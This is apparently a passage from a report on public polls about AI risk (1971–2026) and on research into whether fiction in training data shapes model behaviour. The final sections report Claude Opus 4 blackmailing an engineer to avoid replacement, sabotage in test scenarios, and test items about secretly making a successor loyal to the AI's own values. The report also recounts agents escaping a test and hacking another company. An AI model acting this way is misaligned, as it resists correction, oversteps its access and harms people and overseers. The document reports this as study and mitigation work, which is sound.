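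Age made a larger difference. Among women aged 50 and over, 40 percent thought computers would take over people's personal lives, compared with 17 percent of women under 30. The older women had grown up before computers existed, but they were also less likely than younger women to have direct contact with one, and the survey data are not enough to tell which factor explains the difference.

### Two American surveys and a doubtful trend

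In 1971, *Time* magazine and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an association of computing organizations, surveyed the American public. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), a short article in the journal *Computer*, probably describes this survey. It reports that a majority of Americans thought computers were improving life, but that the public had serious concerns about several matters.

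Some of the percentages survive in a later survey by *Creative Computing*, a magazine for computer enthusiasts. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reports the answers that 843 people in the United States and Germany gave between February and July 1975. They were not a random sample, and about a third had training or experience in using computers. Ahl writes that 36 percent were students or other young people, but his table lists 543 young people and 300 adults, so 36 percent is almost certainly the adults' share.

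Ahl compared a few answers with those from 1971. In the AFIPS and *Time* survey, 54 percent of people agreed that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number. According to Creative Computing, the figure for adults was 37 percent four years later, which Ahl called a positive shift in attitude. This comparison is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring a trend, but it doesn't show one, because the wording was only similar and a sample with so many computer users would probably have been less worried in 1971 too.

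Approval of using computers to store and check people's credit ratings went the other way, falling from 75 percent in 1971 to 64 percent in 1975. The unusual sample can't easily explain this fall, since one would expect computer users to approve of computers more than other people do, though they may also have known more about how such records could go wrong. The worry is about lenders and privacy. A computer that holds a false credit record isn't out of control in this report's sense, because the lender can correct the record.

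Ahl put four statements under the heading "Computer Threat to Society". Adults' answers, from the table in Creative Computing, show how loosely he used the word "threat":

- A person today cannot escape the influence of computers: 92 percent agreed. Someone could say the same about electricity without being afraid of it.
- Computer polls and predictions influence the outcome of elections: 48 percent agreed. This is a worry about what pollsters and broadcasters do with computers.
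- Computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number: 37 percent agreed. An organization decides to treat people this way, and the computer makes it cheaper.
- Computers isolate people by preventing normal social interactions among users: 19 percent agreed. The harm comes from using computers too much, and the machine needn't do anything unexpected.

Of the adults, 63 percent thought computers would create as many jobs as they eliminated, and 16 percent disagreed. Young people were more pessimistic, with 40 percent agreeing and 29 percent disagreeing. This is again a fear of losing work to machines that do what their owners bought them to do.

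None of *Creative Computing*'s seventeen statements, or the nineteen in the Canadian survey, is about whether a computer might disobey, resist being switched off or attack anyone. These questionnaires neither support nor refute the claim that the public already feared runaway machines, because nobody asked people about that fear. Anyone who bases the claim on a total of all the worries about computers is mostly counting fears about jobs, bills and records.

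### Australia in 1983

Morrison found more worry than he expected from Lee's results. The Australians in his survey were very concerned that computers would take jobs and dehumanize people, and uneasy about the control computers could exercise over their lives. He suggested that attitudes might have changed over the previous decade, and that computers would meet resistance around the world if people in other countries felt the same way.

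The two surveys come from different countries and different years, which weakens the comparison. Lee's study came out in 1970, but if his interviews took place in 1963, the gap is about twenty years. The Canadian results also show that these worries were common well before 1983. In 1971, most Canadians already expected computers to cause unemployment and felt that individuals were becoming numbers, and more than a quarter thought computers would take over people's personal lives.

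The surveys of this period share too few questions to show whether the fear of losing control of computers grew. Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, complained that most writing on how computers affected people was still polemic, without measurements. The new scale he developed for measuring attitudes to computers was useful for later research but couldn't show what people had thought in 1963.

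Morrison's finding about control is closer to the subject of the stories than anything about unemployment or privacy, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the Canadian statement about computers taking over. An Australian who disliked the idea of computers controlling her life might have imagined something like Colossus, or just as easily a bank clerk who refused her a loan and said that the computer wouldn't allow it. In the clerk's case, a person is still in charge of the machine, and she is afraid of what he will do with it, or that he will let it decide for him.

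## Polls on AI, 2015 to 2026

In 2016, the polling company YouGov asked people in Britain which three things were most likely to wipe out the human race. Only 5 percent included robots or artificial intelligence. After six years of tracking, the share suddenly rose by 10 points in 2023 (YouGov 2023). At the time, ChatGPT was new, and senior people in AI had just signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

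Some of that rise may have little to do with AI. People could name only three dangers, so someone who feared AI a great deal but feared nuclear war, climate change and pandemics more would not have named it. When people stop naming one danger, as they may have done with pandemics once Covid faded, they name another in its place.

Cave and Dihal had sorted ideas about AI into four pairs of hopes and fears. In 2019, they and their colleague Kate Coughlan published *Scary Robots*, a survey based on those pairs. They gave a representative sample of just over 1,000 people in the UK a short description of each hope and each fear. Only two of the eight descriptions, an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than concerned. The other two hopes worried people more than they excited them. Respondents were most familiar with the ideas about automation, followed by the idea that AI would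 become more powerful than humans. Some of those who said a description worried them may never have thought about it before the survey.

In 2020, Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues published *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, a survey of 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. Most people in every country expected AI to change society a great deal. Worry was more common in Australia, Canada, France and the United States, and excitement in Brazil, India and Nigeria. The comparison is rough, because people who answer online surveys are less typical of their country in India or Nigeria than in Canada. The survey also covers every kind of worry about AI, so it can't show whether Americans were more afraid than Nigerians of losing control of it.

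### Six American polls in the autumn of 2026

In September and October 2026, at least six national polls asked Americans about the dangers of AI. The London firm Public First conducted the first for the news site Politico, questioning 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, which add up to the 63 percent in the headlines. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI, while 31 percent wanted it to continue.

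CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought that the United States had to develop it, and faster than China.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found similar support for slowing down AI development. Fifty-five percent called slower development a good thing, 13 percent called it a bad thing, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Seventy-three percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

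The main figure in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, is also 73 percent, by coincidence, but here it is the share of adults who were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of all adults, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent were somewhat concerned.

On 8 October, the Associated Press published a poll it ran with the research center NORC. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control, and 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Later that month, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked people to rate several risks of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 percent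 saw a high risk of human extinction.

### From 73 percent to 6 percent

Depending on the poll, a journalist could have reported that three-quarters of Americans feared for the survival of the human race, or that one-third did. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes an earlier survey by the magazine *The Argument*, in which 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

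| Poll in 2026 | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Politico, September | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| ABC News and partners, October | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| *The Argument*, May and June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
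| *The Argument*, May and June | AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% |

Most of the spread comes from the wording. Quinnipiac asked about whether future AI systems could "potentially" threaten human survival, and "potentially" covers even very unlikely threats. "Concerned" can mean that a person thinks the disaster is probable, or only that it would be terrible. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can still be somewhat concerned, because the loss would be so great.

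Politico's respondents had to judge how big the risk was, but "moderate" is an easy answer for anyone who hasn't thought much about it, and it may mean a 5 percent chance to one person and a 40 percent chance to another. Without the moderate answers, Politico's figure drops to 37 percent. That is close to the 33 percent who saw a high risk in the ABC poll, so public opinion was probably similar in both polls, and the results differ because the polls used different thresholds for counting someone as worried.

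YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults whether they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, and 75 percent said they were. A similarly soft question in the United States, which used "could potentially" instead of "could eventually," got almost the same result.

Sometimes the answers don't fit together logically. In another American survey, YouGov found that 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That share should be well above the share concerned about AI alone, because "a technology" also covers other dangers, such as nuclear weapons. But when YouGov asked about AI alone in June 2025, 43 percent were concerned. People apparently respond to the particular danger a question brings to mind, and the phrase "a technology" is too general to suggest many.

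The last row of the table covers importance rather than belief. In Jain's figures, 25 percent of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their two most important issues. Only about 2 percent both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. Most of the few voters who ranked it there must have had other reasons, such as jobs. The voters who expected extinction may have answered seriously, since the question set no date. A person may believe that extinction will happen in 300 years, or that no politician can prevent it, and vote on the price of food.

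### Harm by people and harm by machines

None of the extinction questions distinguishes between a machine that escapes its makers' control and one that obeys an owner who wants to kill people. Quinnipiac did ask people which of the two kinds of danger concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose human beings using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, systems that act for themselves through software tools. Another 2 percent expected no harm, and 12 percent had no opinion.

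The Quinnipiac University Poll gives both this result and the 73 percent as shares of all adults, so we can calculate limits on their overlap. Even if all of the 33 percent who chose AI agents as the greater danger were also concerned about human survival, at least 40 percent of adults were concerned about survival but did not choose agents. That is more than half of everyone who was concerned, though some of them had no opinion on the second question. Since 52 percent were more afraid of the people who use AI, and 73 and 52 add up to 125, at least a quarter of all adults must have held both that view and the concern about survival.

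More than 33 percent of Americans feared that AI would act by itself. The figure was that low largely because respondents had to choose between that danger and human misuse, even if they feared both. When CBS News and YouGov asked about the two separately the week before, a majority worried about each. In both polls, more people worried about human misuse than about AI acting by itself.

The fear of misuse is not a fear of losing control as this report defines it, because somebody is still directing the machine. It resembles the worry of Canadians who thought in 1971 that the wrong people would get hold of their records, although the possible harm is now human extinction rather than a leaked file.

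People can fear an autonomous AI without believing that machines will become superior to humans. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). In the film *WarGames*, the computer WOPR nearly starts a nuclear war, although it isn't generally more intelligent than the people around it.

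Far more people see a risk of handover than of extinction. In the ABC poll, 62 percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov (2025) found a wider gap in June 2025, when 50 percent of Americans were very concerned that AI would make people more dependent on technology and only 16 percent were very concerned that it would end the human race. Dependence is easier to imagine because people who need a phone to find their way across town already have some experience of it. They could still put the phone away, so worrying about dependence doesn't mean expecting it to be irreversible, as it is for the citizens in Forster's story.

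The same ABC poll found that 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the highest figure for any risk in The Pulse of NH's report. Some respondents may have been thinking of an AI agent that breaks in without orders, and others of a criminal who uses AI to break in, so it is hard to say which fear the figure reflects.

### Wanting human control

In the AP-NORC poll, 8 in 10 Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control. This is weaker evidence of fear than it may seem, because people often want to keep things they don't expect to lose. Nearly everyone would say it is important for airliners to have working brakes, including passengers who never worry about them.

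In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of adults thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 25 percent were not concerned about a threat to human survival. Those figures add up to 116 percent, so at least 16 percent of adults gave both answers. This means that at least about 64 percent of the people who weren't concerned about human survival still wanted guardrails. They may have been thinking of fraud, jobs or their children's schoolwork.

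The phrase "human control" also doesn't specify which humans. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust those leaders might tell AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control because they want officials to control the executives. About as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control, so support for human control may partly reflect a general wish for government action.

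None of the six American polls reports how likely people think it is that the makers of an AI system will be unable to stop it. A pollster would have to ask this to measure the fear of losing control itself.

### Britain and Russia

In an online poll for the popular science site Naked Science from 3 to 6 November 2026, the research company Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears that AI might get out of human control were justified or exaggerated. *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (Komsomolskaya Pravda, 2026) reports that 18 percent called the fears definitely justified, 41 percent probably justified and 31 percent exaggerated. The newspaper says that "more than 60 percent" thought they were justified, but its figures add up to 59.

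Even this question is about other people's fears, since a Russian respondent could think it reasonable for experts to worry without worrying himself. But it specifically mentions loss of control, and not extinction, jobs or criminals.

The age gap ran in opposite directions in the two countries. In Russia, 68 percent of people over 60 thought the fears were justified, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. In the United States, AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and the ABC poll found that young people were the most likely to call AI bad for society. But the American questions were about AI in general, which young Americans have particular reasons to dislike because they are looking for their first jobs. The contrast may therefore come from the different questions rather than from a difference between Russians and Americans. Older people everywhere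 might be more afraid of runaway machines, while younger people are more annoyed by AI. Only a survey with the same questions in both countries could settle this.

In a September 2026 Opinium poll in Britain, 37 percent wanted to pause the most powerful AI systems until there were stronger safeguards, and 18 percent wanted to stop developing them altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. When Quinnipiac asked Americans a similar question earlier, 30 percent wanted to stop until the systems' safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted to slow down. The answer options differ too much to rank the two countries, but large numbers in both wanted companies to go more slowly.

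### What has risen since 2023

Each of these figures measures opinion at a single point in time. Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare. The best trend question on extinction comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines respondents who were very concerned and somewhat concerned.

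| Date | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first poll, from YouGov (2023), had a sample of 20,810 adults. The second, also from YouGov (2023), had 1,989, and the third, which MarketingProfs reports, had 1,110. The ten-point fall between the first and the third is much too large to be sampling error. Americans apparently became less worried about extinction in the first two years of ChatGPT, while AI was improving. The surge of worry in the spring of 2023 may have been partly a reaction to the novelty.

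The surrounding questions may have contributed to the fall. In April 2023, this question came last in a poll of only three questions, as YouGov explains, and earlier questions can affect people's answers.

The six-point rise from March to June 2025 is less certain. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June survey. If the March survey had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is nearly 6 points, so the rise only just exceeds it. Concern in June was still slightly below its 2023 level, so a pollster could use this series to report a rise since 2024 or a slight fall since 2023.

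YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44. The rise among liberals is large enough to suggest that concern in the country as a whole was higher than in 2023, unless moderates had become much less worried. It doesn't show that Americans in general had become more worried, since conservatives hadn't.

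Other trend questions measure a broader dislike of AI. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. The share was 53 percent in September 2026. The Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. In June 2025, 50 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 52 percent of 3,488 adults in June 2026, a change within the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) says that Americans have grown more worried over the years, so most of that increase must have come before the summer of 2025.

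Answers to these questions show that Americans were gloomier about AI in 2026 than a few years earlier, but not that their fear of losing control of it also grew. A person may expect more harm than good from AI for other reasons, such as higher electricity bills.

### An escape, the warnings and the polls

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, so for a time nobody was directing the agents or able to stop them. This was a literal loss of control, though it did not require a machine that hated people or wanted to rule them.

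In early September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he thought AI might be on a path to wiping out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10 percent within a decade. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay that called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Politico's pollsters started work the day after the essay was published.

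The escape and the warnings may have frightened the public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Most people also seem to have taken the warnings as sincere, since only 26 percent in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders were talking about extinction as a marketing stunt.

But the most alarming figures, Politico's 63 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent, have no earlier results to compare with. They would be evidence of an effect only if the same questions would have produced lower numbers in June. They might have, but the numbers might also have been the same, since three-quarters of the British already said they were concerned when YouGov asked a similar question.

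Pollsters who repeated a question found little change. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The escape was also already public by the August poll. Quinnipiac asked its question about daily life in March, before the escape was public, and the result in September was 2 points lower.

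Much of the worry predated the summer. In the spring of 2026, Chapman University asked Americans about their fears, and two fears of AI made the top ten for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third, and the fear that it would hurt the economy ranked seventh. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year.

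Companies were also building data centers, which raised fears about electricity prices, water and noise, and 65 percent of the adults in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed having one in their community. An election was coming, politicians were taking sides on AI, and President Trump called the warnings a hoax. This political division may help explain why concern about extinction rose among liberals but not among conservatives, though YouGov's comparison goes back to 2023, and the two groups may have diverged long before anyone heard of the escape. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that in the week after Amodei's essay, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap between the parties should have been smaller if the news alone had determined what people thought.

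Opinium's poll in Britain is the closest thing to direct evidence of cause. Almost one in four adults there said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it might one day threaten humanity. Most of them had only cut down. The respondents gave this reason themselves, which is more direct evidence than the timing of two events. But people are poor judges of why they do things, and concern for humanity is a more flattering reason to give up a chatbot than boredom. LBC doesn't compare their claims with records of their AI use before and after.

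The cause of even a sharp rise in September would have been unclear, because the escape, the resignation, the essay and the political argument came so close together. To separate their effects, a pollster would have had to question the same people repeatedly through the summer and find some who had heard about the escape but not the warnings.

The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, about its October poll. He explained the fear by citing a film. "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody," he said, adding that people relate to it. Fortune reports that he himself worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job.

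## Experiments on whether the stories change people, and AI models

Ron Theusch, the truck driver, cited *The Terminator* to explain why other people fear AI. Films and fear of AI could be linked for at least three reasons. Watching many films about murderous machines may lead people to expect real ones. Anxious people may be more likely to choose those films, or to remember them. Or the films may just be the first thing people think of when a pollster mentions AI, and hardly affect what they believe.

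These explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because most people have seen some of the films. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey they cite, 58 percent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, a category that mixes fiction with news shared by friends. Because so few people have never seen a robot film, researchers mostly compare those who watch a lot of science fiction with those who watch a little.

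### Fear among science fiction viewers

In May 2015, Chapman University's national survey of American fears asked 1,541 adults how afraid they were of robots that make their own decisions and take their own actions, robots replacing people at work, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. Answers ranged from 1, "not afraid", to 4, "very afraid". The average was 1.93, just below "slightly afraid", but about 26 percent fell into groups that were clearly afraid.

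People who watched more science fiction were only slightly more afraid. The correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so viewing accounted for less than half of one percent of the differences in fear. If half of all Americans were heavy viewers and half light viewers, about 52 in 100 heavy viewers would be more afraid than the typical American, compared with 48 in 100 light viewers. Better educated people were less afraid, and this correlation was stronger, at −0.13.

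The survey measured viewing with a single question that covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies as well as science fiction, so someone who watched only vampire films would have counted as a heavy viewer. The link with robot films could therefore be stronger than 0.06.

Fear of robots correlated much more strongly with other fears than with watching science fiction. The correlation was 0.36 for fear of drones, 0.25 for loneliness and 0.23 for unemployment. Loneliness has no obvious connection with robots, so some people are probably more fearful in general, or more willing to tell a survey that they are afraid. *People afraid of robots much more likely to fear losing their jobs* reports that people who feared robots and other technology they didn't understand also had more anxiety-related mental health problems, which is consistent with the anxiety coming first. But anxiety would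 explain the link with viewing only if anxious people also watched more science fiction, and they might just as plausibly avoid it.

Another approach is to compare countries that tell different stories. Mantello, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *My Boss the Computer*, write that fiction has greatly influenced how the public sees AI, and list *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *Ex Machina* among the dystopian examples. They contrast these with the friendly robots of Japan's *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*. But in a 2007 comparison of nearly 500 people, which they also cite, Americans were the most positive about robots and the Japanese were more negative, the opposite of what we would expect if such stories shaped opinion.

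The survey by Mantello and colleagues suggests the opposite. In it, 64 percent of Japanese students had a trusting attitude to being managed by AI, while 75 percent of Europeans and North Americans were worried or neutral. But the 75 percent includes neutral students, who aren't afraid. All 1,015 students were also at one university in Japan, and Americans who go to Japan to study may not be typical Americans. Even a reliable difference between Japan and the United States could come from their labor markets as easily as from their cartoons.

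### The "killer robots" experiment

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether reminding people of robot films changes their answers about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person making the decision. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results in Good Authority. The survey also included a list of popular films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones people had seen. Half the sample got the film questions first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

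Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. This counts against the idea that people express fear in polls only because a film has just come to mind, at least when the subject is weapons. But the experiment would probably have missed a real shift of three or four percentage points, because with 500 people in each half, chance alone can produce a gap of about six.

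People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans. The fans' greater opposition is a correlation, like the one in the Chapman survey. The reminder's effect on them is better evidence of cause, because Young and Carpenter decided who got the reminder. The size of that effect is uncertain, because there may have been few such fans. If they made up a tenth of the sample, the groups with and without the reminder would each have had only about 50 of them, and chance could produce a gap of about 20 points. The researchers measured the effect in the same questionnaire as the reminder, so nobody knows whether it lasted even a few hours.

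When people explained their views in their own words, they gave moral and tactical objections, and few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter had already found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whether the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or used a drier description. She concluded that campaigners were drawing on a fear the public already had. But the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" may by itself make people think of the Terminator, and people can absorb an idea from a film and later offer it as their own opinion.

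Opposition to autonomous weapons also differs somewhat from the fear of losing control, because a person may object to a weapon that does exactly what its general wants.

### When a film makes robots less strange

Films about robots don't necessarily make people more afraid of them. In another experiment, psychologists showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film understood humanoid robots more clearly afterward. People with a clearer understanding tended to connect such robots more closely with themselves, and those who did were more open to them. The psychologists argued that science fiction can give meaning to technologies that would otherwise be unsettling.

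The comparison between the two groups supports only the finding about clearer understanding. The later steps are correlations, so the experiment doesn't prove that the film made anyone keener on robots. It also tested only one film, and a story about a likable robot may well have a different effect from one about Skynet. The Chapman survey added up all the science fiction each person had watched, which could hide opposite effects that cancel out.

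### How a story could get into a model

Researchers can train one AI model on stories like *Frankenstein* and another without them, a kind of experiment nobody could run on children. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes stories about HAL and Skynet, reviews of those stories, and many serious arguments about whether AI will kill everyone.

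A model that has learned to continue text may continue a story about an AI the way such stories usually go. If it is told that it is an AI and that an engineer is about to switch it off, it may do what AIs in stories usually do in that situation. This hypothesis doesn't require the model to be frightened, resentful or conscious. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) warned that even a blog post predicting that powerful models will have bad goals could make a model more likely to adopt them. "Misalignment" means behavior that goes against what a model's makers or users want.

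### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic believes that something like this happened to its own models. In the blackmail test that Newport described, the model reads company emails showing that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. They concluded that it came mainly from pretraining and that post-training had failed to remove it. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, which didn't teach Claude how to behave when it could use software tools. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on its expectations of how an AI would act in one, which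 it "most likely" learned from science fiction.

One of their tests supports part of this explanation. In a scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, apparently because post-training had tied good behavior to that name. The result suggests that the model plays a character, but it doesn't show which books or films the character came from.

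Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the character. They used a model to write stories in which an AI follows Anthropic's "constitution", the company's written principles for Claude. None of the stories were about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. The researchers trained one model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories and then on ordinary chat, and another on the chat alone. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often.

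In a larger experiment, training on documents about the constitution combined with stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers also compared training on documents alone with training on documents plus about 12,000 stories, and found that adding the stories reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories showed an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation or setting healthy boundaries, but the researchers don't know whether this mattered, and any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

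These experiments show that good stories can help, but not that bad stories did the damage, since good stories could also correct misbehavior that had another cause. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehavior without fiction. In one set of experiments, they lowered it from 22 percent to about 1 percent with 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. They did equally well with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem. Claude may therefore have needed better guidance regardless of what was in its earlier training data.

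Anthropic publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. That wording covers essays and news reports as well as fiction. The headline also omits half of Anthropic's explanation, that its own post-training didn't correct the problem.

### A model that never read about HAL

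To find out whether existing text does harm, researchers have to remove it from a model's training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), making it much smaller than the leading commercial models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on an ordinary collection of text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unfavorable mentions of intelligent nonhuman characters such as HAL.

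The researchers trained other models on the ordinary collection plus millions of artificial documents about AIs facing difficult choices. In some documents the AI behaves badly, and in others it considers doing so but decides against it. In one version, the researchers spread these documents throughout training, and they made up about 1 percent of the text. In another, they added a smaller batch only at the end.

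The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether what the models learned carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

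| Change to the training text | Situations in the documents | New situations | Situations in the documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The figures after post-training come from tests in which the instructions told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

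Removing the text about AI lowered the misaligned share by 14 points in one set of questions and 18 in the other, which is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. But a model guessing at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so the ordinary model's 45 percent is little evidence of a tendency to rebel. The 74 percent is more striking because it is well above chance.

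The filter was also crude. It flagged more than 9 percent of the pretraining text, which the researchers replaced with repeated passages from the rest, so the two models differed in more than their knowledge of AI. Because each full training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, the researchers couldn't repeat runs to see how much the results varied by chance.

The batch of bad examples at the end contained about 500 million tokens, less than a thousandth of everything the model read, but it had a much larger effect than ten times as many spread throughout. After post-training, the model that had read about bad AIs throughout misbehaved in 21 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in post-training. Old novels and film reviews are scattered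 through a developer's text, so they may do less harm than one would expect from the 74 percent figure.

All these figures describe choices on a written test. The models were too weak for realistic tests that required carrying out a plan, so a model that picked the misaligned answer might not have been able to blackmail anybody.

### Novels or essays

Tice and colleagues' main experiment can't show whether fiction or other writing caused the damage, because their filter removed both. Their artificial documents also mixed the two, with science fiction passages and film plots as well as research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters. A clearer test would remove novels and film plots from one model's training text, essays on AI risk from another's, and both from a third's.

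Researchers separately tested two collections of friendly fiction, and both did much less good than the documents about AIs in situations like those in the test. One collection had 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a good AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These works averaged about 169,000 tokens each, the length of a long novel. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was an artificial symbol.

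One likely reason is that most of a novel is about other things, as the new *Huckleberry Finn* is still mostly about a trip down the river. The successful documents also resembled the test questions, which gave them an advantage. When the researchers told the model trained on the symbol stories to act as that character, it did better than the ordinary model. But its training text had also gone through the filter, so the stories may not account for all of the improvement.

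Tice and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' success with stories. Kutasov's team used more capable models, and its stories described the AI's reasons as well as its actions. Tice and colleagues suspect that their small models couldn't apply a lesson from an everyday story to a high-stakes decision. Neither team tested the other's stories on its own models, so it is unclear whether the stories or the models explain the different results.

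*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (a hyperstition is an idea that helps to make itself true) tentatively favors removing fiction about psychotic machines, including "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", from the text used to train AI models. It opposes removing essays that explain why an AI might seek power, because the same principles appear in so much other writing. It also expects many new stories about good AIs to be naive, since a realistic good future with AI is hard to imagine.

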